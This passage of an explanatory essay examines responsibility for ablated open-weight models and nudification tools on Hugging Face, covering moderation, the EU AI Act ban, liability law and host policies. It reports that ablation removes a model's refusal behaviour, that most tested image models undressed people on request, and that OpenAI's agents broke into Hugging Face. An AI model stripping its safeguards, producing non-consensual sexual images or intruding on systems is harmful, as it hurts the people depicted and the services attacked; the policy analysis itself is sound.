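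Hugging Face also relies heavily on other people to find violations. In July 2025 journalists sent it links to models for making pornographic images of celebrities, including one of an actress who looked like a teenager. It removed some of them but left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A spokesperson said the company was always working to identify such content and asked people to report it. Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one account with more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of prominent people in and around politics.

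Hugging Face can act quickly once it is told about a problem. In October 2026 the security firm Aikido reported 42 phishing pages on the site, 23 of which had been up for more than a year. All were offline within two weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands*. Fake login pages are easy cases, though, because nobody defends them. Reporting a model is also needlessly awkward. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This could alert the uploader and draw attention to a harmful file, although the company also accepts reports by email.

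Nvidia may soon be responsible for these decisions. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, announced on 3 September that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Some reports treat the purchase as complete, but Attack of the Fanboy's *Nvidia Spends $13 Billion to Buy AI Model Development Platform* gives the first half of 2027 as the expected closing date, if regulators approve. Huang promises to keep the site open to models from every developer and not to require Nvidia's hardware. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, quotes a further statement that Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation, but none of these statements settles whether ablated models will stay on the site.

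### Sexual images as a test of host responsibility

AI Forensics studied Hugging Face's Spaces, demonstration apps that run in a browser. It collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had an AI model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. AI Forensics then gave nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces one plain request each to undress the person in an AI-generated photograph, and seven did.

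AI Forensics put up its own image-editing Spaces and recorded requests for a week to see what people ask for. Users got an error message instead of a picture. After removing duplicates, the group had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. An AI model sorted them, and researchers checked part of the sorting by hand. About 790 requests (73%) were sexual. Of these, 83% were requests to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7%, about 50 requests, targeted a child.

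It is doubtful that the 73% is a lower bound, although AI Forensics calls it one because its Spaces didn't advertise sexual content. People whose requests failed could have reworded them and been counted more than once, and free demos may attract people whose requests better-known services refuse. AI Forensics also couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. Even a far lower share would still be a good reason to add filters.

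The study looked at demonstrations rather than edited checkpoints, and the models in it may never have had a safeguard to remove. Responsibility differs between demonstrations and checkpoints because Hugging Face could require a filter on a Space, which runs on its infrastructure, but not on a file on someone's laptop.

The law has also gone furthest on sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mondaq, the ban covers putting a system on the market for this purpose or without reasonable safety measures, and using one to make such content. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked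 Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. Hugging Face was not among the services named.

The AI Act ban, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), refers to an "AI system". A Space that undresses people would presumably count as one, but a bare checkpoint or adapter may not, because the Act treats models and systems separately. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and the final version may clarify this.

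Creating or sharing sexual images of someone without their consent is already illegal in the UK. By June 2026, according to Transformer, the UK had also passed legislation against distributing tools for making such images, but it was not yet in force. In the US, sharing the images is illegal and some states also ban creating them, but no federal law then explicitly banned distributing the tools. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not cover the models that make them.

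A ban on tools works best when a tool's purpose is plain, as it is for an adapter named after a celebrity and built for a pornographic image generator. An ablated language model has no single purpose, so lawmakers would find it harder to define an offence. Members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of ablated models in late April 2026. WXXI News quotes one of them, Tennessee Republican Andy Ogles, who was frightened by how easy the models were to get. Neither this demonstration nor the one in September seems to have led to a federal law on altered models. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it isn't aimed at people who edit a downloaded copy.

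### The firm that runs the model

The small firm is the most clearly responsible for the edit's effects, though it knows the least about the edit. Under the AI Act, a company that builds a model into its own product may be the provider of the resulting system, and its duties depend on what the system is for. If the care app counted as high-risk, most of those duties would start only in December 2027 or August 2028, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them.

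Ordinary liability may matter sooner. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by the wrong dose could claim against the firm without proving carelessness, but would still have to show that the app was defective and caused the harm. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably protect the hobbyist. The consultant's position is less certain and might depend on whether the upload was part of their business.

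This arrangement is defensible because the firm chose the model and could have tested its answers about medicines. But a successful claim would compensate one person and leave the faulty checkpoint available to everyone else.

### How much hosts and redistributors should do

The argument for acting on hosts is mostly that it would make edited models less convenient to get. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is different. The difference is small for a model that fits on a laptop, since the edit takes minutes, but larger for a model like GLM-5.3, which is too big for most people's hardware. Someone who rents a server for a day would find a finished copy much more useful than instructions for making one. A few accounts produce most of the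 compressed copies, so rules for redistributors could also cover many models at once.

The most practical objection to removing models is that they reappear elsewhere, as models banned by Civitai did on Hugging Face. Even uncontroversial removals can leave copies elsewhere. In November 2026 a researcher scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face and found five that contained a Windows trojan and tampered chat templates. At least two were advertised as uncensored. Hugging Face disabled all five after 2,428 downloads, but one copy was still available from Ollama's registry when *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) described the case. The developer of Heretic is preparing to keep that tool available if platforms remove ablated models.

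Removing a model is less effective if the file reappears on an obscure site, but it still has some effect because people have to look harder to find it. Sites that accept banned models may also check less carefully for malware, which would expose everyone who downloads from them, including people who want an uncensored model to help write a novel.

Defenders sometimes need models that refuse less. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on closed models blocked the company's attempts to use them to analyse the attack. Co-founder Thomas Wolf said the company had to switch to an open model, which it could adapt and run on its own machines, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. This is good evidence for the value of open weights but weaker evidence for hosting ablated copies publicly, since a competent security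 team can adapt a model in private. Smaller organisations and academic researchers would lose more without public copies. Andy Arditi, who helped discover the refusal direction that ablation removes, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about it.

Hosts can also end up deciding what people may say. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company had removed models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden. In one case, a co-founder cited Hugging Face's rule against impersonation without consent and a ban on political purposes in the terms of a separate piece of software. A blanket rule against weakening a model's refusals would create the same problem on a larger scale. It would cover r1-1776, the version of DeepSeek's model that Perplexity retrained to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

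These objections are strong against removing every ablated language model, but much weaker against removing tools for undressing people or models that their publishers advertise for crime. A host can also restrict access without deleting anything. The ablated GLM-5.3 that remained on the Hub already required users to accept conditions, and a host could ask for proof of identity before releasing the most capable edited models. Under the Commission's guidelines, reasonable user verification is compatible with a free licence. Such restrictions would inconvenience researchers less than a ban, but would not affect copies already elsewhere.

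Hosts could also require uploaders to declare any changes they made to a model's weights. They couldn't enforce this automatically, because current detectors flag too many harmless models, and a dishonest publisher would lie. But most people who publish ablated models already say so, and the consultant had no reason to hide the dozen edited facts. If the rule had also required the hobbyist to copy the declaration to the compressed version, the firm would have known which doses to check.
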